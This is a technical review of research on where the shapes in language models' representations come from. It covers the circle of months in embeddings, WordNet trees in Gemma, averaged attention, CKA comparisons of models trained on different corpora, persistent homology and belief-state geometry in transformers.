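| Months | Numerical: frequencies and relative sizes of the waves | Not tested | Visual |
| Years | Numerical: the same, plus how fast a probe's error falls | Not tested | Visual |
| US states | Visual | Visual | Visual |

Karkada and colleagues estimated the decay rate for months and years from the Wikipedia counts before drawing the theoretical curves, so they had little room to adjust the prediction to fit the embeddings. They plotted Gemma's hidden states next to those curves and compared the dot products between months and between years. The months formed a circle, and the years formed an open, bending curve. For geographic states, the leading components varied slowly across the map in both Google models, as they do in the theory.

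A visual match can still be strong evidence about order. Twelve months can be arranged in a ring in almost 20 million ways, not counting rotations and reflections, so the calendar order is very unlikely to appear by chance. But any theory in which neighbouring months have similar vectors predicts that order. Testing the formula for exponential decay specifically would require measuring the sizes of the waves in Gemma. The counts also come from Wikipedia, not Gemma's training text, so the match depends on regularities that the two corpora share.

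Some features of Gemma's vectors come from how the model divides text into tokens, not from the word counts. Gemma splits years into single digits, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have unusually similar hidden states. For the names of US states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of the comparison.

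When the prompt was only the name of a month, May was out of place in every layer of the language model, as it was in the static embeddings. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer, so context allowed a correction that a static embedding cannot make.

### The circle without the month pairs

The theory derives the circle from how often the months appear with one another, so Karkada and colleagues deleted those counts. In a co-occurrence matrix covering 25,000 words, they set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, again with May left out of the components. The dot products between the months' new vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

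The time of year, the latent variable behind the original symmetry, explains this result. The matrix still contained the entries that pair the months with words such as "ski" and "beach", and these entries contain enough information about each month to determine its position.

A small calculation shows how this works. Each of the four seasons has a place on a yearly clock, as do some seasonal words. The matrix entry for any two words is the cosine of the angle between them, so winter has an entry of 1 with a winter word, 0 with a spring word and −1 with a summer word. All the entries between seasons are then set to zero, and the embedding keeps only the two leading components. The dot product of winter and summer, whose original entry was −1, is −0.45 with one seasonal word per season, −0.85 with ten and −0.98 with a hundred, so with enough seasonal words the embedding nearly restores the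 deleted entry.

The restoration depends on the word vectors having few components. If the embedding kept every component, the products of word vectors and neighbour vectors would reproduce the zeros exactly. With fewer components, it keeps only the patterns that involve the most words. Karkada and colleagues prove this for a large vocabulary of seasonal words. Entries in the matrix lie between −2 and 2, so deleting a 12-by-12 block can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24. The leading seasonal eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so the deletion has little effect in a large enough vocabulary.

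The researchers also tested how many other words it takes to put the months in order. The months came out in the right order, this time including May, when the matrix contained only the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, with the entries between months still at zero. They did not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. As the researchers added seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number, so halving it took about four times as many words. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but by less. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for how strongly their vectors varied with the months, so these words were not an independent sample. The test with all 25,000 words did not involve this selection.

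The circle therefore depends on the whole vocabulary, not on the pairs of words that someone would naturally inspect. The deleted entries were 144 out of 625 million. Anyone who looked only at sentences mentioning two months, or filtered them out of a corpus, would miss most of what produces the shape. This supports the claim that the corpus causes the shape, but the cause is spread across too many word pairs to capture in a short list.

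The experiment has two limits. Karkada and colleagues changed the matrix, not the text. Deleting whole sentences from the text would also remove the other words in them. They cite earlier work in which analogies involving pairs such as king and queen survived the removal of sentences containing both words. They also did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the result applies directly only to static embeddings.

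### Trees in Gemma 2B

For trees, Nava and Wyart measured how closely the prediction matches the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B.

They kept the 11,735 nouns that have one clear meaning and that Gemma represents with one token. WordNet gives some nouns several parents, so they kept only one parent for each. They then sampled 15-word trees from the resulting tree, of the same kind as for static embeddings, with one word at the top and two, four and eight words on the levels below. Only 21 words had enough suitable words below them to serve as the top. Every possible tree under a given top word was equally likely to be sampled.

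For each tree, the theory predicts 15 patterns in order of strength, and the dot products of Gemma's vectors give 15 observed ones. Comparing them one by one would be unfair, because splits at the same level can mix. Suppose the theory predicts one pattern for flower against tree and another for bird against fish, and the model has the sum and the difference of the two. Each observed pattern matches each predicted one only halfway, yet the two pairs span the same plane. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the spaces that the k strongest patterns span:

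g(k) = (1/k) · Σ_a Σ_b (u_a·v_b)²

where u_1 to u_k are the observed patterns and v_1 to v_k the predicted ones, all of length one. The score is 1 if the two spaces are the same and averages k/15 if the observed space is random.

They compared the scores with two shuffled baselines. One reassigned the vectors among all the words, to test whether it matters which vector belongs to which word. The other, which was stricter, rearranged only the 15 vectors within each tree. Gemma's unembeddings scored well above both baselines across the 21 top words, as the static embeddings did. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 words could serve as the top, and most scored above the stricter baseline.

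An unembedding is the same in every context, which makes it the part of a language model most like a static embedding. Hidden states change with context, so they are a harder test. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B single words such as "Animal" and recorded the hidden state in the middle layer. The scores were again above the baselines, but the agreement was "much weaker". They used the same simple prompt throughout and did not search for the best layer, so another prompt or layer might do better. For now, there is much less evidence that hidden states contain the predicted trees than that unembeddings do.

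Nava and Wyart's work also weakens Park and colleagues' proposal that hierarchical geometry exists because it is useful. If the difference between a bird and other animals is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", a model can replace a bird with a fish without changing whether it is representing an animal. Park and colleagues found that such directions in Gemma are nearly perpendicular. Nava and Wyart found the same in vectors they constructed from the exponential decay alone, without a language model. The near-perpendicular directions are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, though a model may still use them.

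### How average vectors move through the layers

All these comparisons use a snapshot of the vectors, but a language model changes its vectors at every layer, in ways that depend on the surrounding text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) asked how much of this change they could predict from averages.

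An attention layer contains several heads. At each position in the text, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions so far and adds up the vectors it reads from them in those proportions. Adler and colleagues averaged these weights over about two million tokens of web text. The result is a table for each head, in which P_st is the average weight that a token of type s, such as "October", gives to tokens of type t. They then estimated what the head adds to the average vector of type s as

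Σ_t P_st · v(c_t)

where c_t is the average vector of type t at that layer and v is the function, fixed by training, that determines what the head reads from a vector. Starting from the input embeddings, they applied this estimate and the model's own feed-forward layers again and again until they reached the last layer. The calculation never processes any actual text. They did this for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two thirds of the corpus.

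They scored the predictions by the cosine similarity between predicted and true average vectors, after subtracting the mean over all types. In separate tests, they replaced the average attention with ordinary co-occurrence counts and removed it entirely, so that each token passed through the model alone. The scores below are averages over layers.

| Source of the weights between tokens | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
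| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| None (each token alone) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The low figure for co-occurrence in Qwen is unreliable because the calculation became numerically unstable in the first layer. Co-occurrence counts did quite well in the other two models, but so did passing each token through alone, with no context. Average attention improves on the no-context result, and using the counts achieves about a third of that improvement in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma.

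Even the row for co-occurrence isn't a prediction from text alone, because the calculation uses the model's trained weights at every step. Average attention is even further from a corpus statistic, since it measures what a trained model does with text. Averages that Adler and colleagues measured on one collection of text also worked on others, which suggests that they depend largely on the model. The method did worse on two Llama models. The attention estimates were as good there as elsewhere, but applying a feed-forward layer once to an average vector poorly approximates applying it to every occurrence and then averaging.

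The averages describe a model best very early in training. Adler and colleagues took Pythia models of three sizes at 19 stages of training and replaced the attention for frequent tokens with averages that depend on which tokens are present but not on their order. Up to about the hundredth training step, the replacement had almost no effect on the loss, although the loss had already fallen by more than three nats (units of surprise based on the natural logarithm). This fits the idea that models learn simple correlations first, but the early learning was taking place outside the attention heads, which were still close to their random starting state and weighted tokens mostly in proportion to how often they occurred.

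After step 128, switching to averaged attention began to raise the loss, and the increase grew rapidly as the models developed induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This change came after the same amount of text in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. By the end of training, the larger models had a lower loss, but all three did about equally badly with averaged attention, so most of the benefit of size came from the use of context.

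Replacing the attention in fully trained models shows what the averages leave out:

| Prompt | Extra loss in GPT-2 small (nats) | Extra loss in Gemma 2 2B (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens that begin to repeat | 9.19 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task, such as hot:cold, then a new word | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.82 | 2.00 |

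On ordinary text, an extra 2.36 nats means the model gives the actual next token about a tenth of its former probability, on a geometric average. The samples were small (48 to 60 prompts of each kind), but the differences are very large. Other GPT-2 heads whose output was far from the averages carried information about a token's position, and one seemed to carry the document's topic. The average vector for "October" is therefore fairly predictable, but its vector in a particular sentence also depends on word order and the topic of the surrounding text.

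### One architecture, five corpora

The most direct way to test what a corpus contributes is to change only the corpus. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, five on each of five corpora. The corpora were children's stories (TinyStories), Python files, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly language and into machine code written out as text. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The five models for each corpus had different random seeds, which set their starting weights and the selection of training text. Parra mainly wanted to compare the models with recordings of brain activity, but the experiment also shows how similar the models' vectors are.

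All the models read the same 243 English sentences, and Parra compared their hidden states with a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, subtract the average vector and list the dot products between all pairs of sentences. CKA is the cosine similarity between two models' lists:

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where K_ij and L_ij are the two models' dot products for sentences i and j. It is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated, reflected or uniformly resized copy of the other. Stretching in one direction lowers it, so CKA measures geometry and not topology. The two small models of the seasons that make identical predictions, one with a circle and the other with a slanted ellipse, have a CKA of 0.80.

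Parra averaged the CKA of models trained on the same corpus over the last eight of the 12 layers:

| Training text | CKA between models with different seeds |
| --- | --- |
| TinyStories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

Models trained on different corpora were less alike. Among the code corpora, C and assembly, which contain the same functions, produced the most similar models, with a CKA of 0.62. The CKA was 0.50 for Python and C, and only 0.23 for Python and machine code. Over all five corpora, the average CKA within a corpus exceeded the average between corpora by 0.06 in the first layer, 0.32 in the fifth and 0.33 in the last. The corpus therefore made a large difference to the geometry, nearly all of it after the first few layers.

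The random models, which had learned nothing, were almost as similar to each other as the assembly models were, and more similar than models of C were to models of assembly. Some of the similarity between networks must therefore come from their shared design and from the sentences. However, this comparison uses only two random models.

Two models can also get a high CKA because their vectors vary substantially in only a few directions. Parra estimated the number of such directions as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. This measure equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. It was at most about 3 for the machine-code models and reached 26 for the TinyStories models, so two machine-code models only have to agree on a few directions to get a high CKA.

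The corpora differed in more than their statistics. In the same number of steps, training went through the Python corpus almost seven times but covered only about a third of the assembly corpus. Nearly two thirds of the Python files were exact duplicates. English sentences are also unfamiliar input for a model of machine code, whose training corpus contained only 1% of their words. Parra treats the geometric results as descriptive and doesn't attribute the differences to particular programming languages.

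The experiment supports a moderate version of the claim, that the corpus is a major cause of the geometry. It counts against the strongest version for distances and angles, because models with the same design and nearly the same training text did not arrange the sentences identically. Their topology could still be the same, because stretching a shape in one model but not another lowers CKA without changing the topology. Every model had the same architecture, so the experiment did not test whether a different kind of network would learn the same geometry from the same stories.

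## What do direct measurements of topology find?

CKA measures geometry, so it cannot show whether two models have the same loops and connected pieces. Researchers look for these with persistent homology, which finds connected pieces, loops and hollow cavities in a set of points.

### Persistent homology

The earlier search for a loop among the four seasons was a small example of this method. The method grows a ball around each point and draws a line between two centres when their balls touch. It fills in each triangle, or larger group, once lines join all its points. As the balls grow, separate pieces join up, loops appear, and triangles eventually fill the loops. The method records the distances between centres at which each feature appears and disappears. Researchers draw this interval as a bar, and they usually treat long bars as real features and short ones as noise.

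Twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a line connects any two of them once a rising distance threshold reaches the distance between them. At 0.518, neighbours connect, and the twelve separate points become one piece with a loop. Points two steps apart connect at 1 and points three steps apart at 1.414, but the hole in the middle stays open. At 1.732, points four steps apart connect, which creates large triangles across the centre and fills the loop.

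The same circle gives a much clearer result with more points:

| Evenly spaced points | Loop appears at | Loop fills at | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (seasons) | 1.414 | 2.000 | 1.4 |
| 7 (weekdays) | 0.868 | 1.950 | 2.2 |
| 12 (months) | 0.518 | 1.732 | 3.3 |
| 365 (dates) | 0.017 | 1.735 | 101 |

Small movements of the points change the bars only slightly. If no point moves by more than δ, the distances between points and the ends of each bar change by at most 2δ. The loop of twelve points therefore survives any movement smaller than 0.30. Stray points are a bigger problem. One extra point at the centre is at distance 1 from all the others, so it fills the loop at 1 instead of 1.732.

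Hidden states from ordinary text scatter far more than this example allows. Gupta and colleagues recorded Llama's vectors for weekdays at the end of short web excerpts. Vectors for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days also moved the vectors towards the centre of the ring, which would help fill the loop. Whether persistent homology finds a ring could therefore depend on how a researcher averages the vectors first.

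Noise is a bigger problem in high dimensions. If the twelve vectors have 4,096 entries each, and every entry contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds about 20 to every squared distance. The loop then appears at a distance of roughly 4.6 and fills at roughly 4.8.

The choice of distance also affects the result. As in the two small models of the seasons, squashing a circle into a narrow ellipse can hide its loop. Cosine distance, another common choice, ignores the lengths of vectors. Wang and Hu (2026) add in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* that some popular topological scores grow with the number of points and the scale of the distances, and that a few very long bars can dominate these scores.

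### Holes in sentences

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, used persistent homology to compare kinds of language model. Their study later appeared in a 2026 volume of workshop proceedings. They did not look at months or weekdays. Each sentence gave them a cloud of vectors, one for each token, and they counted the holes in the cloud. They combined the counts into a score called perforation:

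φ = H_1 log 2 + H_2 log 3 + H_3 log 5 + …

where H_1 is the number of loops, H_2 the number of hollow cavities and so on, and the logarithms are of successive prime numbers. A sentence with three loops and one cavity scores 3.18. Since e^3.18 is 24, or 2³ × 3, one can recover the separate counts by factorising.

Higher-dimensional holes get more weight, but some of them are artefacts. When the loop of twelve points fills, four large triangles cross the centre at once and enclose three cavities, although a circle has none.

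The researchers sampled 2,000 sentences at each stage of training. They trained their recurrent models, which were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), on English, German and Japanese text, and trained others on random text with the same vocabulary and sentence lengths. One random corpus kept the real word frequencies, and the other made all words equally common.

| Model | Vectors | Average perforation during training |
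| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, real text | Input embeddings | Falls from the mid-teens to near 0 |
| LSTM, real text | Hidden states | Rises from near 0 to the mid-teens |
| LSTM, random text | Hidden states | Falls from about 2 to near 0 |
| Convolutional network, real text | Middle layers | Rises slightly, to between 3 and 6 |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters | All six layers | Drops sharply, then stays below 2 |

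Fitz and colleagues describe the topology of the LSTMs' input embeddings as nearly constant, but their plots show this only after a steep fall during about the first 20 passes through the data. In the convolutional network, the first and last layers lost their holes while the middle layers gained some. In Pythia, every layer ended up with few holes.

The random corpora are good evidence that text affects topology, because the LSTMs developed holes only when word order carried information. But differences between architectures suggest that text alone doesn't determine topology. The convolutional network had clearly fewer holes than the LSTMs, even though Fitz and colleagues trained them on the same data. Pythia is a less fair comparison with the LSTMs because it trained on a far larger and more varied corpus and divides words into smaller tokens. Fitz and colleagues suspect that the pattern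 of connections inside a network is responsible, and that transformers have so few holes because each layer connects every position with every other (or, in GPT-style models, only with earlier ones). They didn't test this by changing the connections alone.

These scores are also crude. Each sentence provides only as many points as it has tokens, and an average count of holes doesn't show which words surround them. An LSTM and a transformer could differ greatly in perforation and still both arrange the months in a ring. The result is evidence against the strong claim that training text determines the overall topology of a model's vectors, but it doesn't show whether particular concepts keep their shape across architectures.

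### Is there a smooth shape to measure?

Researchers who describe a model's topology usually assume that its vectors are samples from a manifold. In a manifold, a small enough region around any point looks like flat space with a fixed number of dimensions, as a small patch of the Earth's surface looks like a plane. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the input embeddings of four models.

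The test counts the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a surface, doubling r roughly quadruples the count, and on a manifold with D dimensions it multiplies the count by about 2^D. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is then a straight line with slope D. If the slope changes significantly at some distance, the token's neighbourhood fails the test.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which lets the slope fall as r grows. The slope falls this way for a long, narrow strip, which is two-dimensional up close but looks like a line at distances much greater than its width. A neighbourhood whose slope rises violates this hypothesis too.

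| Model | Tokens | Fail the manifold test | Share | Also fail the looser test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

A token failed the test if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if its neighbourhood were regular, was below 0.001. At that threshold, about 50 of GPT-2's tokens would fail by chance even if every neighbourhood were regular, so the shares of tokens that failed mean little unless the p-values are corrected for the number of tokens. Robinson and colleagues report that the smallest p-values account for multiple testing. GPT-2's smallest is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Even without a correction, chance would produce a p-value that small in only about one vocabulary in 700, so at least a few tokens do seem to be irregular.

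The claim that the whole vocabulary is not a manifold is based instead on how much the slope varies between tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at small distances the slope is 20 or less for a quarter of GPT-2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Slopes this steep are hard to measure, though. At GPT-2's median slope of 389, a 3% increase in distance would raise the count from one token to more than the entire vocabulary. The test also cannot distinguish a sharp point from a very tight bend, and it is valid only below a certain distance, which the researchers estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

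A space can have loops without being a manifold. A figure of eight has two loops but is not a manifold, because of its crossing point. Persistent homology would still count the loops correctly. But Modell and colleagues' formula for lengths requires a smooth path, and distances measured along an irregular surface can change a lot when the points move slightly. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work that found tokens with no close neighbours. The number of connected pieces then depends on the distance at which one stops joining points.

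The months could still form a clean loop even though the vocabulary as a whole is irregular. Many of the tokens that failed are fragments such as "aunder", which can be part of "launder" or "maunder". Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens, but the tokens that fail differ significantly between them, so the irregularities must depend on training as well as on the list of tokens. The two models differ in both their training text and their learned weights, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of the learner.

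### Comparisons between models

Models from the same family tend to have similar topology. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) measured the outputs of 27 text-embedding models on 11 datasets, using persistent homology, several estimates of dimension and other measures. The results clustered by model family more than by size. A classifier using these measurements could identify which model had produced the vectors for an unfamiliar dataset with 66% accuracy, compared with 4% for guessing. However, the most useful single measurement was a form of dimension, not a count of holes. Models in a family also usually share both an architecture and much of their training data, so the clustering can't separate the effects of the two.

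Wang and Hu examined how separate points merge into connected pieces, but not loops. Their score is the rank correlation between two models' distances over the pairs of inputs whose links join pieces in either model, so it depends on the order of those distances, not their size. In a comparison of 17 language models, the score was high between the Qwen2.5 family and a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, but CKA was low. Part of the arrangement of the points can evidently survive training that changes the geometry a great deal.

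There is less evidence about random seeds. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, which means they trained them further on smaller, specialised datasets. These contained examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both, and the researchers tracked the models' hidden states for 750 prompts. In Gemma-3-1B, the rate at which the loops changed peaked near the twentieth step and then fell, following almost the same curve for all three seeds and all three datasets. The starting model made more difference. On the same data, the lengths of the bars for connected pieces became less even in the three models without earlier instruction training but more even in Phi-3, which already had such training.

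Those seeds all began from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot show whether pretraining on the same corpus always produces the same topology. The fifty pretraining runs in *PolyPythias* (2025) are better suited to this question. Linear probes for grammatical and other linguistic properties gave similar results across its seeds, but these probes do not measure homology.

### The topology of a corpus

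In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) also compute persistent homology, but from text without vectors. They leave out very common words, treat each remaining word as a point, and connect all the words that appear together in a sentence, adding the sentences in order. If one sentence contains "odd" and "square", another "square" and "remainder", and a third "odd" and "remainder", the three words form a loop. A later sentence containing all three words fills the loop.

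Each text's score is the total lifetime of its loops, measured in sentences, divided by the average total for randomly shuffled versions of the same text. A score below 1 means the real text has fewer or shorter-lived loops than chance would produce. For 24 texts of each kind, cut to 300 sentences, the median was 0.54 for mathematics, 0.67 for philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories. Corpora therefore differ measurably in this kind of topology. But these loops reflect the order in which a writer combines words, and they have no obvious counterpart among a model's vectors.

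No published study appears to compare the topology of a corpus with that of a language model trained on it. Kapulkin and Kershaw analyse only text, including text that models wrote. Karkada and colleagues compare text with models' vectors, but they test the vectors' geometry rather than their topology.

Such a comparison would need a distance between words that researchers derive from the text alone and choose before examining the model. One candidate is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of what follows each word. The comparison should also include sets of words with different predicted shapes. For instance, the 365 dates should produce one long-lived loop and the years since 1700 none. Researchers could use random clouds with the same number of points and dimensions to determine how long a bar must be to count as more than noise, and untrained networks to identify any loops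 that come from the architecture.

Besides comparing bars, the test would have to check the order of the words around each loop, because persistent homology ignores labels. For example, Nielsen and colleagues' two clock-face models both have a ring, but the rings have different tokens next to each other.

An experiment would have to vary both the text and the architecture to separate their effects. Parra varied the corpus but not the architecture. A cleaner design would use two artificial corpora with the same word frequencies and sentence lengths, but the hidden time variable underlying the words would be cyclic in the first and linear in the second. Researchers would train transformers, LSTMs and convolutional networks on each corpus, using several random seeds. If text alone sets the topology, every network trained on the first corpus should develop a correctly ordered loop, and no network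 trained on the second should.

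## Do models learn the statistics of text or the process that produced it?

Word counts explain the circle of months, and according to Karkada and colleagues, those counts follow from the time of year that a passage is about. Some researchers start from such hidden causes. They argue that if a hidden process generates a text, the best way to predict the text is to work out what state the process is in, so training should give a network a representation of that state. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. This view seems to conflict with the claim that a model's internal shapes come from its corpus.

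### Belief states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on artificial texts generated by hidden Markov models, so the hidden process was known exactly. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and outputs a token at each step.

Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then outputs the token for the state it is now in 85% of the time, and each of the other two tokens 7.5% of the time.

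Someone who knows these rules but sees only the letters can't be sure which state the process is in. The belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the letters so far. (The name comes from probability theory and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) When a new letter x arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state η into

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

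where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting from state i, moves to state j and outputs x.

Before any letters, the three states are equally likely. If the first letter is A, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next letter is B:

| Step | State A | State B | State C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after the letter A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
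| After allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by each state's probability of outputting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Reversing the letters to BA would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the belief state depends on the order of the letters as well as on which ones have appeared.

Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller one inside it, shifted towards that letter's corner. A long context applies many such maps in turn, and the belief states of all possible contexts form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

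Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone, with contexts of up to ten letters. They fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final hidden states to the belief states, and the mapped points formed the fractal. The fit improved as the loss fell. A map fitted on a fifth of the contexts also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which context, the map sent every context to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce the fractal from just any set of vectors.

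However, Mess3 is a weaker test than it looks, because its belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). A network that encoded only next-token probabilities would have the same fractal.

A second process separates belief states from next-token distributions. It outputs two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Suppose a reader knows that it has just seen the first bit of a group of three. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the next-token distribution is the same. The belief states differ because the first bit helps determine the third. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token distribution.

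Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the states themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). The match with distances between next-token distributions was much weaker (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers joined the hidden states from all the layers.

A recurrent network has to keep such distinctions because it can't recover anything it drops from memory. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the argument is less conclusive there, and Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that their results support. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the bits perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require the linear arrangement, though training tends to produce it.

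### Processes with several parts

Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once, such as the topic, the tone and the season. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, and representing a belief over them takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. If the variables are independent given the text so far, a model can track each one separately with two numbers, for a total of ten.

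In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network learns to track several processes separately or jointly. They ran five small processes side by side, three of them Mess3, and combined each set of five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in a token revealed its five parts. Covering 95% of the variation in a transformer's hidden states took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. The theory predicted 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. The directions for different processes also became nearly perpendicular. Some of this structure was already present in the input embeddings, before any layer had combined information across positions.

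To look for an inductive bias, the researchers tested a case where tracking the five processes separately is inaccurate. They replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, so a reader can't tell which tokens are genuine. But a token that fits the likely state of one process is probably genuine, which makes it better evidence about the other four. Beliefs about the five processes then become correlated, and tracking them separately loses that information.

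At every noise level, the transformers still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. For part of their training, these networks therefore had a simpler structure than they needed to match the statistics of their text, and that simplicity must have come from the learner. Recurrent networks showed a similar pattern, though it was less clear in wider networks.

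In November 2026, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this to processes that influence each other (*Beliefs in Feedback*). They connected two such processes, or "agents", so that each one's output became the other's input, and trained a transformer on the joint sequence. By the end of training, linear probes recovered each agent's belief state from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992.

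The researchers also replaced the network's representation of one agent's belief state with the one a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief state implied. This kind of edit worked less well for some other processes.

The number of dimensions that separate tracking saves grows quickly with the number of agents. With five agents passing messages round a circle, the joint belief state has 59,048 dimensions, while the separate ones have 40 in total. Many of the joint dimensions hardly vary, but joint tracking would still need 124 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation, about eleven times as many as the trained network used.

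### Why belief states are also statistics of text

None of this refutes the corpus view, because belief states can be defined without mentioning a hidden process. Shai and Marzen's team point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences, so a learner that sees only the sequences cannot tell which model produced them. But the sequences do determine the probability of every continuation after every context. In the most compact model of a process, two contexts have the same belief state exactly when every continuation is equally probable after both. With an endless corpus, someone could find these probabilities by counting, without knowing what process produced the text.

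Ehrlich and colleagues' work supports this reading. They prove that any joint sequence of two outputs can be described as two agents in a loop, so finding two "agents" inside a network does not prove that two agents wrote its text. They also trained networks on sequences from which they had removed one agent's outputs. This changed the geometry even though the agents were the same. The exact belief states occupied about 22 dimensions instead of eight, and the networks used 27 on average instead of 16.

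A map can be a statistic of text in the same sense. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) trained small networks on the moves (left, right, up or down) of a random walker that has to reach a fixed point on a grid after 20 steps. The best prediction of the walker's future moves depends only on its position and the time elapsed. Once these are known, earlier moves don't improve the prediction. In the transformers, the first attention layer produced a representation of position and time that was nearly the same whether the walker had one possible destination, two, or obstacles in its way. Later layers converted it into probabilities for the next move. Position and time describe the walker's world, but they are also the best summary of its past moves for predicting the next ones, so there is no clear answer to whether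 the network learned the world or the statistics of the moves. Recurrent networks predicted the moves equally well without forming this map as a separate stage.

Belief states do rule out a narrower version of the corpus view, in which pair counts determine all the structure. In the process with two random bits and a third that compares them, every pair of bits is uncorrelated. For this process, the co-occurrence matrix from which Karkada and colleagues derive circles would contain only zeros, yet the transformer arranged 36 states in a definite pattern. The process is an extreme case, though, and pairs of words in natural language are very informative. It is still an open empirical question how much structure beyond pair counts networks learn from ordinary text.

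### Looking for belief states in language models

Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models' training text is unlikely to contain them. After 5,000 to 10,000 letters, the predictions stopped improving. Linear probes could then read the belief state from the language models' hidden states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. In two of the four families of processes, these hidden states contained more information about the belief state than the correct next-token probabilities do. Replacing the belief state in the later layers changed the predictions to match the new belief state.

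These high R² values are partly misleading, because the same probes also gave surprisingly high values on strings in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. The largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Still, the processes were invented for the experiment, so no table of counts from the training corpus could contain their geometry. Training may have taught the models a general way to infer hidden states, but the particular geometry came from the prompt.

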